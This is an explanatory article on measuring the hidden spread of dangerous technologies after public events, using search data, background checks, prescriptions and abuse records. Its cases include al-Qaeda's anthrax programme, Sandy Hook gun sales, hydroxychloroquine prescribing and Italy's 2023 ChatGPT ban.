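# Measuring the hidden spread of dangerous technologies after a public shock

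## What is hidden diffusion, and why is it measured indirectly?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among people or groups. Researchers measure it either as a stock (how many people have the technology at a given moment) or as a flow (how many acquire it each week). Both are fairly easy to measure for an ordinary consumer product, because manufacturers report sales and survey firms can ask households. Diffusion is hidden when the holders have reason to keep quiet and nobody else has a complete list of them. This has long been true of weapons, and more recently of software that anyone can copy, including some AI models.

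Interest in measuring diffusion tends to rise after a salient event, a widely noticed occurrence such as an attack, release, leak, ban or shutdown, after which diffusion may change. The target quantity is the number people then want to know, such as the number of new holders, capable users or harmful uses. Since nobody can look it up, researchers use a proxy, an observable series that stands in for it, such as web searches, registrations, downloads or abuse reports. But the event also leads people who will never own the technology to search for it, talk about it and worry about it. The attention effect is the part of a proxy's movement that comes from curiosity, news or fear rather than from acquisition or use.

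Sociologists face the same counting problem when they study drug use and other stigmatised behaviour. In *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Heckathorn (1997) called a population hidden when it has no sampling frame (a list from which to draw a random sample) and admitting membership could be threatening. Standard surveys of such people get few responses, and those responses lack candour. People who hold a dangerous technology illegally, or who intend to do harm with it, meet both conditions.

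### Five stages that "spread" can refer to

A report that a technology is spreading may mean that more people know of it, want it, have it, can make it work or have used it to hurt someone. These are separate quantities to measure, and different people can observe each one.

Awareness is knowing that the technology exists and roughly what it does. Search companies and publishers can see awareness forming, but their records are private and commercially valuable, so outsiders get aggregates at best. Pollsters could ask about awareness and would probably get honest answers, since knowing about a technology isn't incriminating. *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* (Müller, 2006) distinguishes having access to information, which requires only that a person could get it if they wished, from acquiring it, which requires actively understanding it. Someone who steals a diary has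 access to its contents but acquires them only by reading it. Page views are closer to a count of access than of acquisition.

Intent is a decision to seek the technology or to do harm with it. The person who makes that decision knows about it, and perhaps a few confidants and an intelligence service do too. Intelligence services rarely publish what they hear because publication exposes the source, and they also miss a good deal. Leitenberg (2005) writes in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* that al-Qaeda had spent several years seeking the means to produce biological agents, and that this emerged only after American forces had overrun much of Afghanistan. The US government appropriated almost $30 billion against bioterrorism within four years, and Leitenberg writes that it did so with virtually no threat analysis.

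Acquisition means obtaining a weapon, a material or a file. Sellers, download hosts, customs officers and registries each see some of it, but legal sellers guard their figures as business secrets and illegal sellers have reason to hide theirs. Most records also stop at the first recipient, so they miss resale, theft and copying. Acquisition doesn't always follow intent either, since many people obtain a technology for harmless reasons and never form a harmful purpose, and a few form one only years later.

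Working capability means that the holder can make the technology do what it is supposed to do. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argued that adopting a military innovation requires both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. He told CNAS (2010), an American security think tank, that the same constraints apply to non-state actors. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use* (2003) gives Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, as an example of a group whose capability did not match its resources. The sect had money, facilities, time and expertise. Its attack killed 12 people, but the wider programme fell far short of its goals.

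Only the group itself, or someone who tests its work, can observe its capability directly, and the group's own claims are weak evidence. Bin Laden claimed in 2001 to have chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* concludes that neither programme was anywhere near that level. Groups will tend to overstate their capability when boasting is useful and understate it when an admission could mean prison. Scientists who could judge what is feasible often have good reasons to stay silent. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues for silence even about details that are already public, and deliberately omits citations that would lead readers to them.

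Even harmful use, which should be the easiest stage to see because it has victims, can go unrecorded. Victims may not know what harmed them, and police or hospitals may not record the technology involved. The detection rate, which is the share of real cases that someone notices and records, is seldom known. Records can also overstate use. The Congressional Research Service observes that some of the most-cited cases of terrorist chemical or biological use turned out to be exaggerated or short of evidence. A count of attacks is also a poor guide to the earlier stages. A Belfer Center analysis recounts how Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, cancelled a planned attack on the New York subway for "something better". A tally of attacks would show zero for that plot, just as it would if nobody had planned anything.

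### Why an event might speed diffusion, and why it might not

An attack or a release can prove that a technology works, give it a name people can search for, and single it out from a long list of alternatives. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the usual terms for these effects. An idea hazard arises when a general idea creates risk even without detailed specifications. Sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to replicate it. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data increases risk, even though they are already "known". There are countless ways to do harm, so finding the promising ones is a large task for an adversary, and loud public discussion of a society's worst vulnerabilities makes that task easier.

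Suppression can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices that someone is trying to hide a secret may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bans and takedowns therefore also count as salient events. However, Bostrom was cataloguing these harms and expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, so the concept gives researchers a reason to look for an increase but no estimate of its size.

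The best-known evidence of an attention hazard in practice is a message that al-Zawahiri sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. It became public by luck, after Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who described them as loot from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, quotes part of it. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, kept voicing concern about how easy they were to produce. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have meant William Cohen, the US Defense Secretary, who had warned about anthrax on television in November 1997.

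Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, treat it as settled that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Tokyo attack of 1995, which would make a different salient event the cause. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a longstanding ambition, which the leaders regarded as an obligation years before 2001. The organisation that al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s already included a committee for such weapons, so its interest in them seems to predate both the Tokyo attack and Cohen's broadcast. The American warnings may have steered that existing interest towards a particular kind of weapon. This is a narrower claim than the one Lewis and colleagues make, and about as much as al-Zawahiri's single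 message can support. He wrote it a month before he and Atif started the programme, and because he was recommending the project to a colleague, he had reason to mention that the enemy feared it.

The programme achieved little. It had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its microbiologist could not obtain the material he wanted. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the group abandoned its laboratory under a successor when the American-led intervention began in October 2001. Awareness and intent had grown, but working capability had not, as far as the record shows. Lewis and colleagues describe an older case that ended much worse. When the Geneva Protocol publicly repudiated biological weapons, Japan concluded that the Western powers thought them useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. The signal was similar in both cases, but Japan had the resources of a state.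 Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a would-be bioterrorist.

A shock can also discourage people from pursuing a technology, since an event that ends in failure and arrests makes both widely known. The Congressional Research Service reports one interpretation that Aum Shinrikyo's troubles are as much a warning about technical difficulty as an example for others, and that terrorist groups have mostly preferred weapons with a proven record.

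Or the attention may simply lead nowhere. After someone posted anthrax letters in the United States in autumn 2001, hoaxes multiplied. The Congressional Research Service takes its figures from a chronology by the Monterey Institute of International Studies: 25 hoaxes in 2000 and 603 in 2001, while actual chemical and biological incidents fell from 48 to 25. An analyst who had added the two together as a measure of "bioterrorism activity" would have seen a rise from 73 to 628, more than eightfold, in a year when real incidents nearly halved. (The letters came late in the year, so they can hardly take the credit for the fall.)

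### From the proxy to the number of holders

Every study of hidden diffusion makes two inferences. One runs from the proxy to the target quantity, and the other from the observed path to the counterfactual, the path that the series would have taken had the event not happened. A small model makes the trouble with the former visible:

P = bD + A

Here P is the proxy, such as a weekly index of web searches, and is the only quantity the researcher observes. D, the target quantity, is the number of new holders that week, b is the signal each of them leaves in the index, and A is the attention effect. Solving for D gives D = (P − A) / b.

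Suppose that b is 0.02 and that the index stands at 20 before the event. If A is zero, there are 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 new holders a week. After the event the index jumps to 80. With b unchanged, all of the following fit:

| New holders per week (D) | Signal from holders (bD) | Attention effect (A) | Change in diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 60 | none |
| 2,000 | 40 | 40 | doubled |
| 4,000 | 80 | 0 | quadrupled |

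The index is equally consistent with every row. It would also be consistent with 500 new holders if A were 70, in which case diffusion would have halved while the proxy quadrupled, somewhat as in 2001. If A cannot be negative, there were at most 4,000 new holders. Lowering that maximum or setting a minimum requires outside evidence that bounds the attention effect.

The index from before the event should also be checked for the effect of curiosity. If curiosity accounted for 10 of the original 20 points, the true baseline was 500 new holders. If it then stays at 10 points while the index rises to 80, the new figure is 3,500. This is a sevenfold increase, but the raw index rises only fourfold, so ignoring the attention effect can understate growth as well as exaggerate it.

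A change in b distorts the estimate in a similar way and is easier to overlook. Suppose A stays at zero and the index again rises from 20 to 80. If the newcomers are careless and each leaves four times the signal, b rises from 0.02 to 0.08 and the number of new holders is still 1,000. If people have instead grown cautious and b has fallen to 0.01, the number is 8,000. The number of new holders can also rise while the index stays at 20. If b falls from 0.02 to 0.005, perhaps because a ban drives buyers into private channels, the number rises from 1,000 to 4,000 with no change in the index.

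When b is unknown but stable, it cancels out of the ratio between the two periods, so a researcher who has accounted for A can estimate growth without knowing how many holders there are. But a salient event tends to change how openly people behave, which could change b. A proxy's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what researchers take it to measure, therefore depends partly on whether b is stable.

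Epidemiologists use the multiplier method to solve an easier version of this problem. They take the number of drug users who attended some service and divide it by the share of drug users who, in a separate survey, report attending it. If a clinic has 200 such patients and a tenth of those surveyed say they went there, the estimate is 2,000. This is the same calculation as D = P / b with A at zero. *Summarizing methods for estimating population size for key populations* lists it among ten common techniques and rates it simple to use, but wrong inputs still produce wrong estimates. In *Risk Behaviors, Prevalence of HIV and Hepatitis C Virus Infection*, a study of a city on the border between China and Myanmar, the count came from a local methadone clinic, and the method required the clinic data and the survey to be independent. In *Using data from respondent-driven sampling studies to estimate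 the number of people*, an Estonian study, the count covered patients at one hospital, so anyone who got treatment elsewhere would have lowered the estimate.

These researchers have two advantages. People seldom enrol in methadone treatment out of curiosity about the news, so A is close to zero, and the researchers can measure b by surveying drug users, though such surveys are awkward. Someone studying a dangerous technology after a public shock usually has neither advantage and must use a value of b from another setting or assume one.

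### From the observed path to the effect of the event

Suppose a researcher has determined A and b, and finds 1,000 new holders in the week of the event and 2,000 in the fourth week after it. The event added 1,000 new holders in that fourth week only if the weekly number would otherwise have stayed at 1,000. If new holders had already been increasing by 20 per cent a week, the same growth would have produced about 2,070 by then without any event, so the event added nothing. If the number had been shrinking by 20 per cent a week, it would have fallen to about 410, and even a count of 1,000 in the fourth week would mean that the event had added nearly 600.

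The dispute over al-Zawahiri's message is an argument of this kind, about whether al-Qaeda would have turned to biological weapons if American officials had said less about them. The case involves one group and one history, so researchers have nothing to compare it with. When an event affects only some of many regions, products or websites, researchers can use the unaffected ones to estimate what would have happened to the others without it. One method is a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of unaffected series.

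The two inferences also compound. Suppose the index of 80 from the earlier example was recorded four weeks after the event, with b at 0.02 and the number of holders already growing by 20 per cent a week. There would then be about 1,930 more holders that week than without the event if A is zero, but about 1,070 fewer if A is 60.

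## What does a jump in search interest show?

Researchers often turn first to web searches as a proxy after a public shock, because the data are free, appear within hours and don't require asking people sensitive questions. Most studies use Google Trends, a public service that charts how popular a search term has been in a given place since 2004. A jump in the chart normally means that the term made up a larger share of searches than before, but it doesn't show that anyone acquired the technology.

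### How Google makes the number

Google samples its searches from a given place and period and calculates the share that contained the term. It divides each share by the largest in the series and multiplies by 100, so the period with the largest share always scores 100. If too few people searched for the term, Google reports a zero. *Online interest regarding violent attacks, gun control, and gun purchase* (Gunn, ter Horst and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google also drops repeated searches from the same internet address within a short, unspecified time.

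Because search interest is measured as a share of all searches, it can fall even when nobody has lost interest. If 1,000 of 50 million searches concern a weapon, and an unrelated event doubles total searches to 100 million, the share halves even though there are still 1,000 searches for the weapon.

The rescaling does more damage after a shock. Here is an invented series in which a news story breaks in week 5:

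| Week | Searches for the term, per million | Score if the chart ends at week 4 | Score if the chart ends at week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 60 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 75 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 (news) | 3,000 | – | 100 |
| 6 | 60 | – | 2 |

Interest doubled in the first four weeks, but once the chart includes the news week, all four scores round to 1 and the growth disappears. A researcher needs that earlier growth to estimate the counterfactual. The chart also makes interest in week 6 look twice as high as in week 4, when it was 50% higher. Requesting the early weeks separately restores their detail, but joining the two charts is harder because a score of 1 can stand for anything from about 0.5 to 1.5.

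Rare terms, often the ones that matter for a dangerous technology, have two further problems. A rise from zero may mean only that searches have crossed Google's reporting threshold. And because Google draws fresh samples, the same request can return different values on different days. If a sample contains about 25 searches for a term, chance will typically move that count by about 5, or 20 per cent. With 2,500 searches, the typical error is 2 per cent. Researchers can reduce this noise by repeating the request on several days and averaging the results.

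Google has also changed how it collects the data, and notes on its charts mark changes from January 2016 and January 2022. A series that crosses either date can shift even if people's searches have not changed.

In July 2025 Google opened an alpha version of a Trends API, which lets programs request the data directly, and said that its values would keep the same scale from one request to the next. That would fix the flattening in the table. But Google offered the API only to a "very limited number of testers", and Urman, Hannák and Baumann, who study search trends, still had no access when they wrote *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026).

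### Which words, and whether people still type them

The researcher chooses the search terms, and small differences in wording matter. Gunn and colleagues explain that Google Trends ignores word order but treats singular and plural as separate terms. A request for "buy gun" also includes searches for "how to buy a gun". After a shock, people may search for a name that did not exist the week before, leaving no earlier series to compare with.

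Google's Trending Now page lists searches that are currently surging, so researchers don't have to guess which terms to look up, but Google keeps only seven days of this data. Urman and colleagues saved the page daily for over a year and collected 7.6 million surges from 125 countries. The median surge lasted 3.3 hours. A weekly chart spreads such a burst over seven days, so it can look like a modest but sustained rise in interest.

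People may also be taking their questions elsewhere. Google now puts a machine-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the results of some searches. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7 per cent of them, and for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions. They cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks to other websites by 38 per cent. Someone who reads the answer has still made a search, so clicks can fall while the Trends figure stays the same. However, a satisfied reader may not search again, and a question put to a chatbot such as ChatGPT never reaches Google Search as that person's query.

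In the notation of P = bD + A, both habits would lower b, the signal that each new holder leaves in the index, but it is unclear by how much. Google says it holds back AI Overviews on dangerous topics, so they may have less effect on searches about weapons than on searches about recipes. The effect of chatbots could be larger or smaller for weapons than for the average topic, since some people will find a chatbot more private than a search engine and others will worry about the account attached to it. A search spike in 2026 therefore may not represent the same number of interested people as one of the same height in 2016.

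### Google Flu Trends

In 2009 Ginsberg and colleagues, most of them Google employees, published the best-known attempt to turn searches into a count. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* tested how closely each of 50 million common American queries followed the share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness, as reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The model used the 45 best-performing queries. It could produce an estimate within about a day, while the CDC's figures arrived a week or two late.

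The service, Google Flu Trends, underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, and Google revised it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the service's estimates were later too high in 100 of 108 weeks, starting in August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of doctor visits for flu was more than double the CDC's. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

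Google's engineers said that heavy news coverage of that winter's flu had prompted healthy people to search, an attention effect that raised A. Lazer and colleagues accepted that this might have contributed but did not think it could explain two years of overestimates. They pointed instead to changes in the search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches, and later to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both features could raise b by leading the same number of sick people to make more flu searches. Lazer and colleagues also objected to how Google had originally selected its search queries, since comparing 50 million queries with 1,152 data points will produce some matches by chance.

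Both explanations could be true, and outsiders could do little to determine how much each contributed because Google never published the 45 queries. But anyone could see that the estimates were wrong, because the CDC published its count a week or two later. Nobody publishes a count like that for the holders of an illegal weapon, so a similar model of its hidden spread could overestimate the number of holders for years without anyone noticing.

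### Searches that follow an announcement

*Information Seeking Responses To News Of Local COVID-19 Cases* (Bento, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) isolates the attention effect quite well. The researchers collected daily searches in all 50 US states and Washington, D.C., from 1 January to 18 March 2020, early in the pandemic. They had restricted access to a Google health service that gave each term's share of searches, without the rescaling to 100. Because states announced their first cases on different days, the researchers could use an event study, comparing a state that had just announced its first case with others that had not, while allowing for nationwide swings in interest and permanent differences between states.

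Searches for "coronavirus" rose by about 36 per cent on the day after a state's announcement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 44 per cent. They had not been rising in the days before the announcement, and they returned to their earlier level within two weeks, even though many states were by then closing schools. The virus had probably been circulating for weeks before the first positive test, so the jump in searches was very likely a response to the news rather than to a sudden rise in infections.

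Searches for "coronavirus symptoms" rose by 52 per cent and those for "hand sanitizer" by 35 per cent, and the sanitizer searches stayed high for the rest of the period. Searches for nearby testing, masks and grocery delivery did not respond. The persistent sanitizer searches may reflect shopping and the brief ones curiosity, but Bento and colleagues had no sales figures to check this against.

### Gun searches and background checks

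In the United States, researchers can partly test whether online searches for guns track sales. Licensed dealers must run a federal background check on most buyers, and the monthly totals are public, though a check is only a proxy for a sale. *Internet search patterns reveal firearm sales, policies, and deaths* (Brownstein, Nahari and Reis, 2020) compared those totals with Google searches. Over the twelve months of 2019, the correlation was 0.96 between searches for "shotgun" and checks for long guns, and 0.97 between searches for "9 mm" and checks for handguns (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

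These figures are impressive, but each comes from twelve points, and two series that both climb towards the end of the year will correlate whether or not they are related. The researchers also tried a range of terms and highlighted the ones that did best. The plain term "gun" had a correlation of 0.74 with all checks over time and only 0.34 across the 50 states. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about 55 per cent of the variation over time and 12 per cent across states. Across states, "9 mm" had a correlation of 0.63 with handgun checks but 0.87 with gun deaths two years earlier, so it isn't clear that the term measures buying.

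A correlation between search interest and purchases in ordinary months may not hold after a shooting. In an ordinary month, searches made out of curiosity are few or at least steady, so the search index can follow purchases closely. After a shooting, more people search out of curiosity, and a researcher who still uses the ordinary ratio to estimate purchases from the index will count curious people as buyers.

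Recalculating the correlation with the event month included might not reveal the mistake. Searches and purchases may both be unusually high that month, and a month that is high in both series tends to raise the correlation even if the search index rose far more than purchases. Brownstein and colleagues cite an earlier correlation of 0.84 between "buy gun" and background checks for 2008 to 2015, a period with several notorious shootings. This is better evidence than a single year, but it doesn't show how large the errors were in the event months, when people most wanted an answer. To show that, a researcher would need to fit the relationship on ordinary months, use it to predict purchases in the event months, and publish the errors.

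Some evidence suggests that a jump in gun-related searches does not always mean a jump in gun purchases. Brownstein and colleagues report that earlier studies found such searches rising by tens or even hundreds of per cent after mass shootings, and they warn that news coverage can drive these searches. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Firearm Purchasing After Mass Shooting Events*, Liu and Wiebe (2019) found that 38.7 per cent of the major shootings they tested were associated with a change in gun purchases; the rest showed no detectable change. The studies did not all cover the same shootings, so the comparison is only suggestive. Tracking an unrelated term alongside the gun terms is a partial safeguard. In *Using Web-Based Search Data to Study the Public’s Reactions to Societal Events*, Menachemi, Rahurkar and Rahurkar (2017) did this with "bicycle" after the Sandy Hook school shooting. This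 method can rule out a general surge in searching, but not curiosity about guns, as the reason for a rise.

Gunn and colleagues investigated which kind of news drives searches about buying guns. They grouped monthly searches into violent attacks, gun control and gun purchase, and fitted a model in which each could respond to the others. A year after a shock, interest in gun control accounted for 22 per cent of the unpredicted variation in purchase searches, and interest in attacks for only 4 per cent. They conclude that people are more afraid of losing the right to buy guns than of the attacks. The lagged effect of gun-control interest is reasonably well estimated, but the same-month effect is indistinguishable from zero (0.36, with a standard error of 0.53). The model also assumes that purchase searches cannot influence gun-control searches within the same month. Because every variable is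 a search series, the study can't show that anyone bought a gun.

*Can Internet search data illuminate the gun policy debate?*, a later post by the team behind the background-check comparison, described spikes in searches for guns and ammunition in March and November 2020 as offering "a real time view" of purchases. The spikes may well have reflected buying, but the post assumed that a relationship from 2019 still held during a pandemic and a contested election, and it offered no purchase data for 2020 to support this.

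### Chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine

Prescription records allow a firmer check for chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, two drugs that doctors use against malaria and autoimmune disease. President Trump promoted them as COVID-19 treatments at a briefing on 19 March 2020 and on Twitter two days later, though nobody had shown that they worked. Niburski and Niburski (2020), in *Impact of Trump's Promotion of Unproven COVID-19 Treatments and Subsequent Internet Trends*, found that Google searches for chloroquine peaked on the day of the briefing. Searches for hydroxychloroquine followed a similar pattern, with another peak on 4 April, when Trump shared further claims about it.

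Searches for chloroquine peaked again on 23 March, after news that a man had died from taking a chloroquine product meant for aquariums. Many people searching that day were presumably reading about the poisoning, but in the index they look the same as people who wanted the drug.

Niburski and Niburski also report a rise in purchases, but their evidence is limited and they ran no statistical tests. Their Google "purchases" come from Google Trends, which measures shopping searches, not completed sales. Their Amazon figures are a software company's estimates and include about 10 extra sales of a book about azithromycin, an antibiotic that Trump had also promoted, and 30 of texts about chloroquine phosphate.

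The prescriptions, however, did rise. Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty Following Initial Reports*, used a database covering 92 per cent of American retail prescriptions. They counted a prescription as new if the patient had not had either drug in the previous twelve months:

| Month | New prescriptions, 2019 | New prescriptions, 2020 | Ratio |
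|---|---|---|---|
| February | 28,741 | 30,476 | 1.1 |
| March | 30,737 | 222,382 | 7.2 |
| April | 31,748 | 106,184 | 3.3 |
| May | 33,140 | 37,537 | 1.1 |

The search spike accompanied a large, short-lived rise in acquisition. But the size of the rise depends heavily on which prescriptions one counts, and the same search spike could seem to confirm any of the resulting figures. In March, all prescriptions for the two drugs rose 1.9-fold, new ones rose 7.2-fold, and new ones from specialists who rarely prescribed either drug, such as ophthalmologists and anaesthetists, rose 81-fold.

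Many of the extra pills went to people who were already taking them. The American figures imply that 45 per cent of the additional prescriptions in March were refills or switches between versions of the drugs. In Australia, where dispensing of hydroxychloroquine roughly doubled that month, *Changes in dispensing of medicines proposed for re-purposing* attributes 78 per cent of the spike to people who had been treated with it before. *Outpatient hydroxychloroquine prescribing at a large academic health system* reports that an American hospital network wrote 571 prescriptions in March, compared with the usual 266. Of the 187 from the last week of the month, 169 continued an existing treatment and only 2 were marked as for COVID-19. More than half were for a 90-day supply, which suggests that patients were stocking up before a shortage. A doubling of prescriptions can therefore overstate the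 growth in new holders nearly as badly as a doubling of searches can.

Searches and prescriptions also peaked at different times. In the American records used in *Association Between X/Twitter and Prescribing Behavior During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, daily hydroxychloroquine prescriptions peaked on 2 April, two weeks after the briefing and the first peak in searches. In the retail data the busiest month was March, so that lag may not hold everywhere. But patients have to see a doctor before getting a prescription, so a study that compared searches and prescriptions within the same few days would have missed some people who acted on what they had read.

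Bull-Otterson and colleagues say they could not tell whether patients took the drugs or stored them. Their data also omit mail-order sales and hospital use. But they could count new patients month by month, which nobody could have done from the searches.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A ban may force people who already use a technology openly to hide their use. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over its collection of personal data. OpenAI restored the service in late April after responding to the authority's concerns. During the ban, Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or through Tor, a volunteer-run network that conceals a user's internet address. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked for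 signs that Italians did so.

The data cover Google searches about VPNs and counts of Tor users in 25 EU countries, on working days from 13 March to 7 April. The estimate of how Italy's figures would have moved without the ban comes from the other countries' data, using a variant of the synthetic control method. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban, VPN searches were 52.2 points above that estimate. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week, which implies an average of about 13 points from Tuesday to Friday.

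Kreitmeir and Raschky describe these as percentage points in the share of searches, but Google had already scaled the series to Italy's own peak, so 52 points is roughly half the height of that peak. It does not mean that half of Italian searches were about VPNs, and it can't be converted into a number of people.

The Tor figures come closer to measuring behaviour. Tor has ordinary relays, whose addresses are public, and bridges, which are harder to block because their addresses are unlisted. The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports that the number of Italians using ordinary relays barely changed (up 0.6 per cent, p = 0.86), while the number using bridges rose by just under 10 per cent and stayed up all week (p = 0.04). This is what one would expect if people wanted to avoid detection. But only one of the two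 measures clearly rose, the data cover one country over five days, and people use Tor for many things besides ChatGPT.

The short search spike may mean that Italians looked for a way round the ban, found one and stopped looking. A person needs to find a VPN only once, so hidden use could have stayed steady while searches fell. But people may equally have given up, lost interest as the story left the news, or switched to AI tools the ban did not cover, such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard. Successful evasion can also lower the Italian figure, because Google Trends sorts searches by the location of the internet address, and an Italian whose VPN connects through Germany will usually count as a German searcher.

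Data on daily VPN connections would have helped to separate these explanations, but Kreitmeir and Raschky could not get them. In the 2023 version of their paper, they instead used records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to compare about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They found that Italian programmers with an organisational affiliation were about half as likely to release software for two working days, after which the rate recovered. They suggested that these programmers had lost time finding a way round the ban and then succeeded.

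The 2024 version replaced that analysis with one that covered more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison countries and used broader measures of output. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and their suggested changes also fared better. More experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. The gain among the less experienced then faded, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that some of these programmers may have gone back to ChatGPT.

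Both versions therefore treat a return to normal as a possible sign of evasion, although the first starts from a fall in output and the second from a rise. If either pattern can count as evidence of hidden use, the GitHub records can't do much to establish it. The bridge figures are better evidence that some Italians evaded the block, at least in the first week. The data stop on 7 April, about three weeks before the ban ended. OpenAI might have been able to count the Italian accounts that kept signing in from foreign addresses during those weeks, but outside researchers had no such record.

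## What do registrations, background checks and abuse reports count?

People may search for "buy gun" out of curiosity, but few go through a background check for that reason. Gun registers, account sign-ups and abuse reports have the same advantage over searches, because each record requires someone to buy, register or report something. But these records count acts, and one person may account for many acts or none. A public shock can change both the number of acts per person and how thoroughly officials and companies record them.

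### What an American background check records

Gun dealers in the United States run background checks through the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) or a state equivalent. The FBI publishes monthly totals for each state but no individual transactions, and it must destroy its details of approved transactions. *Handgun Acquisitions in California After Two Mass Shootings* (Studdert, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons why the number of checks differs from the number of guns people acquire.

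Many guns change hands without a federal check, and Studdert and colleagues cite estimates as high as 40 per cent. Federal law requires no check when two private individuals in the same state trade a gun, although several states require one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*. In 28 states, holders of certain permits can also buy from a dealer without a new check, as SGB Media's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks Positive for Second Straight Month* explains. Checks also miss guns that people make at home, including 3D-printed ones, which tend to become known only when police recover them.

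States also run checks on people who apply for a permit to carry a concealed gun, and some routinely rerun them on existing permit holders, though neither kind of check involves a purchase. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, therefore publishes its own series without permit checks. In May 2026 the FBI's total was 1,780,230, down 10.9 per cent on a year earlier, while the association's figure was 1,105,758, up 3.2 per cent, according to SGB Media's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks Positive for Fifth Straight Month*. The permit checks that make up the difference fell by 27 per cent. Gun buying therefore probably grew a little that month, even though the raw total fell sharply.

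A single check can also cover several guns. Suppose a state records 100,000 extra checks after a shooting. If a fifth of them are for permits and the rest cover 1.1 guns each on average, people bought 88,000 extra guns. If none are for permits and each covers 1.3 guns on average, they bought 130,000. In P = bD + A, b is the number of checks per gun, and A includes permit checks even though they don't come from curiosity. Both b and A could change after a shooting, since frightened people may apply for permits and buyers may get two guns at once instead of one.

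### The Sandy Hook estimate

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. President Obama called for tighter gun laws within days and proposed them on 16 January 2013. The Senate rejected them on 17 April. *Firearms and accidental deaths* (Levine and McKnight, 2017) uses this period to study what happens when many Americans buy guns at once.

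The economists began with weekly Google searches from 2010 to 2014 for "buy gun" and "clean gun". They intended the second term to pick up people handling guns they already owned, perhaps after taking them out of storage. *Wellesley Faculty Find that a Jump in Gun Sales* (2017), a summary from the economists' own institution, Wellesley College, reports that both searches surged in the four months after the shooting, particularly when Obama spoke about new legislation. Searches returned to their earlier level once the Senate voted.

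Levine and McKnight then compared background checks with the number expected from the trend and the time of year. The excess was about 3 million, which they interpreted as 3 million extra guns. It was the largest spike since records began in 1998, according to The Spoke's *The Law of Unintended Consequences*. Total sales exceeded 600,000 guns in the four days from 19 to 22 December. Pacific Standard's *Sandy Hook Claimed Many More Lives Than We Realize* quotes the finding that sales did not later fall below normal. This makes it unlikely that most buyers had merely brought forward a planned purchase.

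In WAMC's *Researchers look for gun violence clues in Google searches and background checks* (2017), a public radio report, Levine acknowledged that checks are an imperfect count of sales because guns bought at gun shows don't require one. (Strictly, this applies to private sellers at the shows, since a licensed dealer has to run a check on any ordinary customer.)

Finally, Levine and McKnight looked at death records. Accidental gun deaths rose by 27 per cent overall and by 64 per cent among children. They estimate that this meant about 60 extra deaths, 20 of them children. *Add at least 57 to the number of gun-related deaths* (Healy, 2017) gives a range of 57 to 66. The increase was larger in states where gun sales per head had risen more. Nobody recorded whether the guns in these accidents were new, and Levine and McKnight do not claim that they were. They argue that people had more contact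 with both new and old guns, so the deaths support the claim that exposure rose but can't confirm the figure of 3 million sales.

### Did the choice of years create the extra deaths?

In *The Science of Selling Gun Control* (2017), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, objected to the study's use of data from 2008 to 2015. It pointed out that this period includes 2015, the year with the fewest accidental gun deaths on record, and excludes earlier years, which had considerably more. It argued that this lowered the average and made the months after Sandy Hook look worse than they were.

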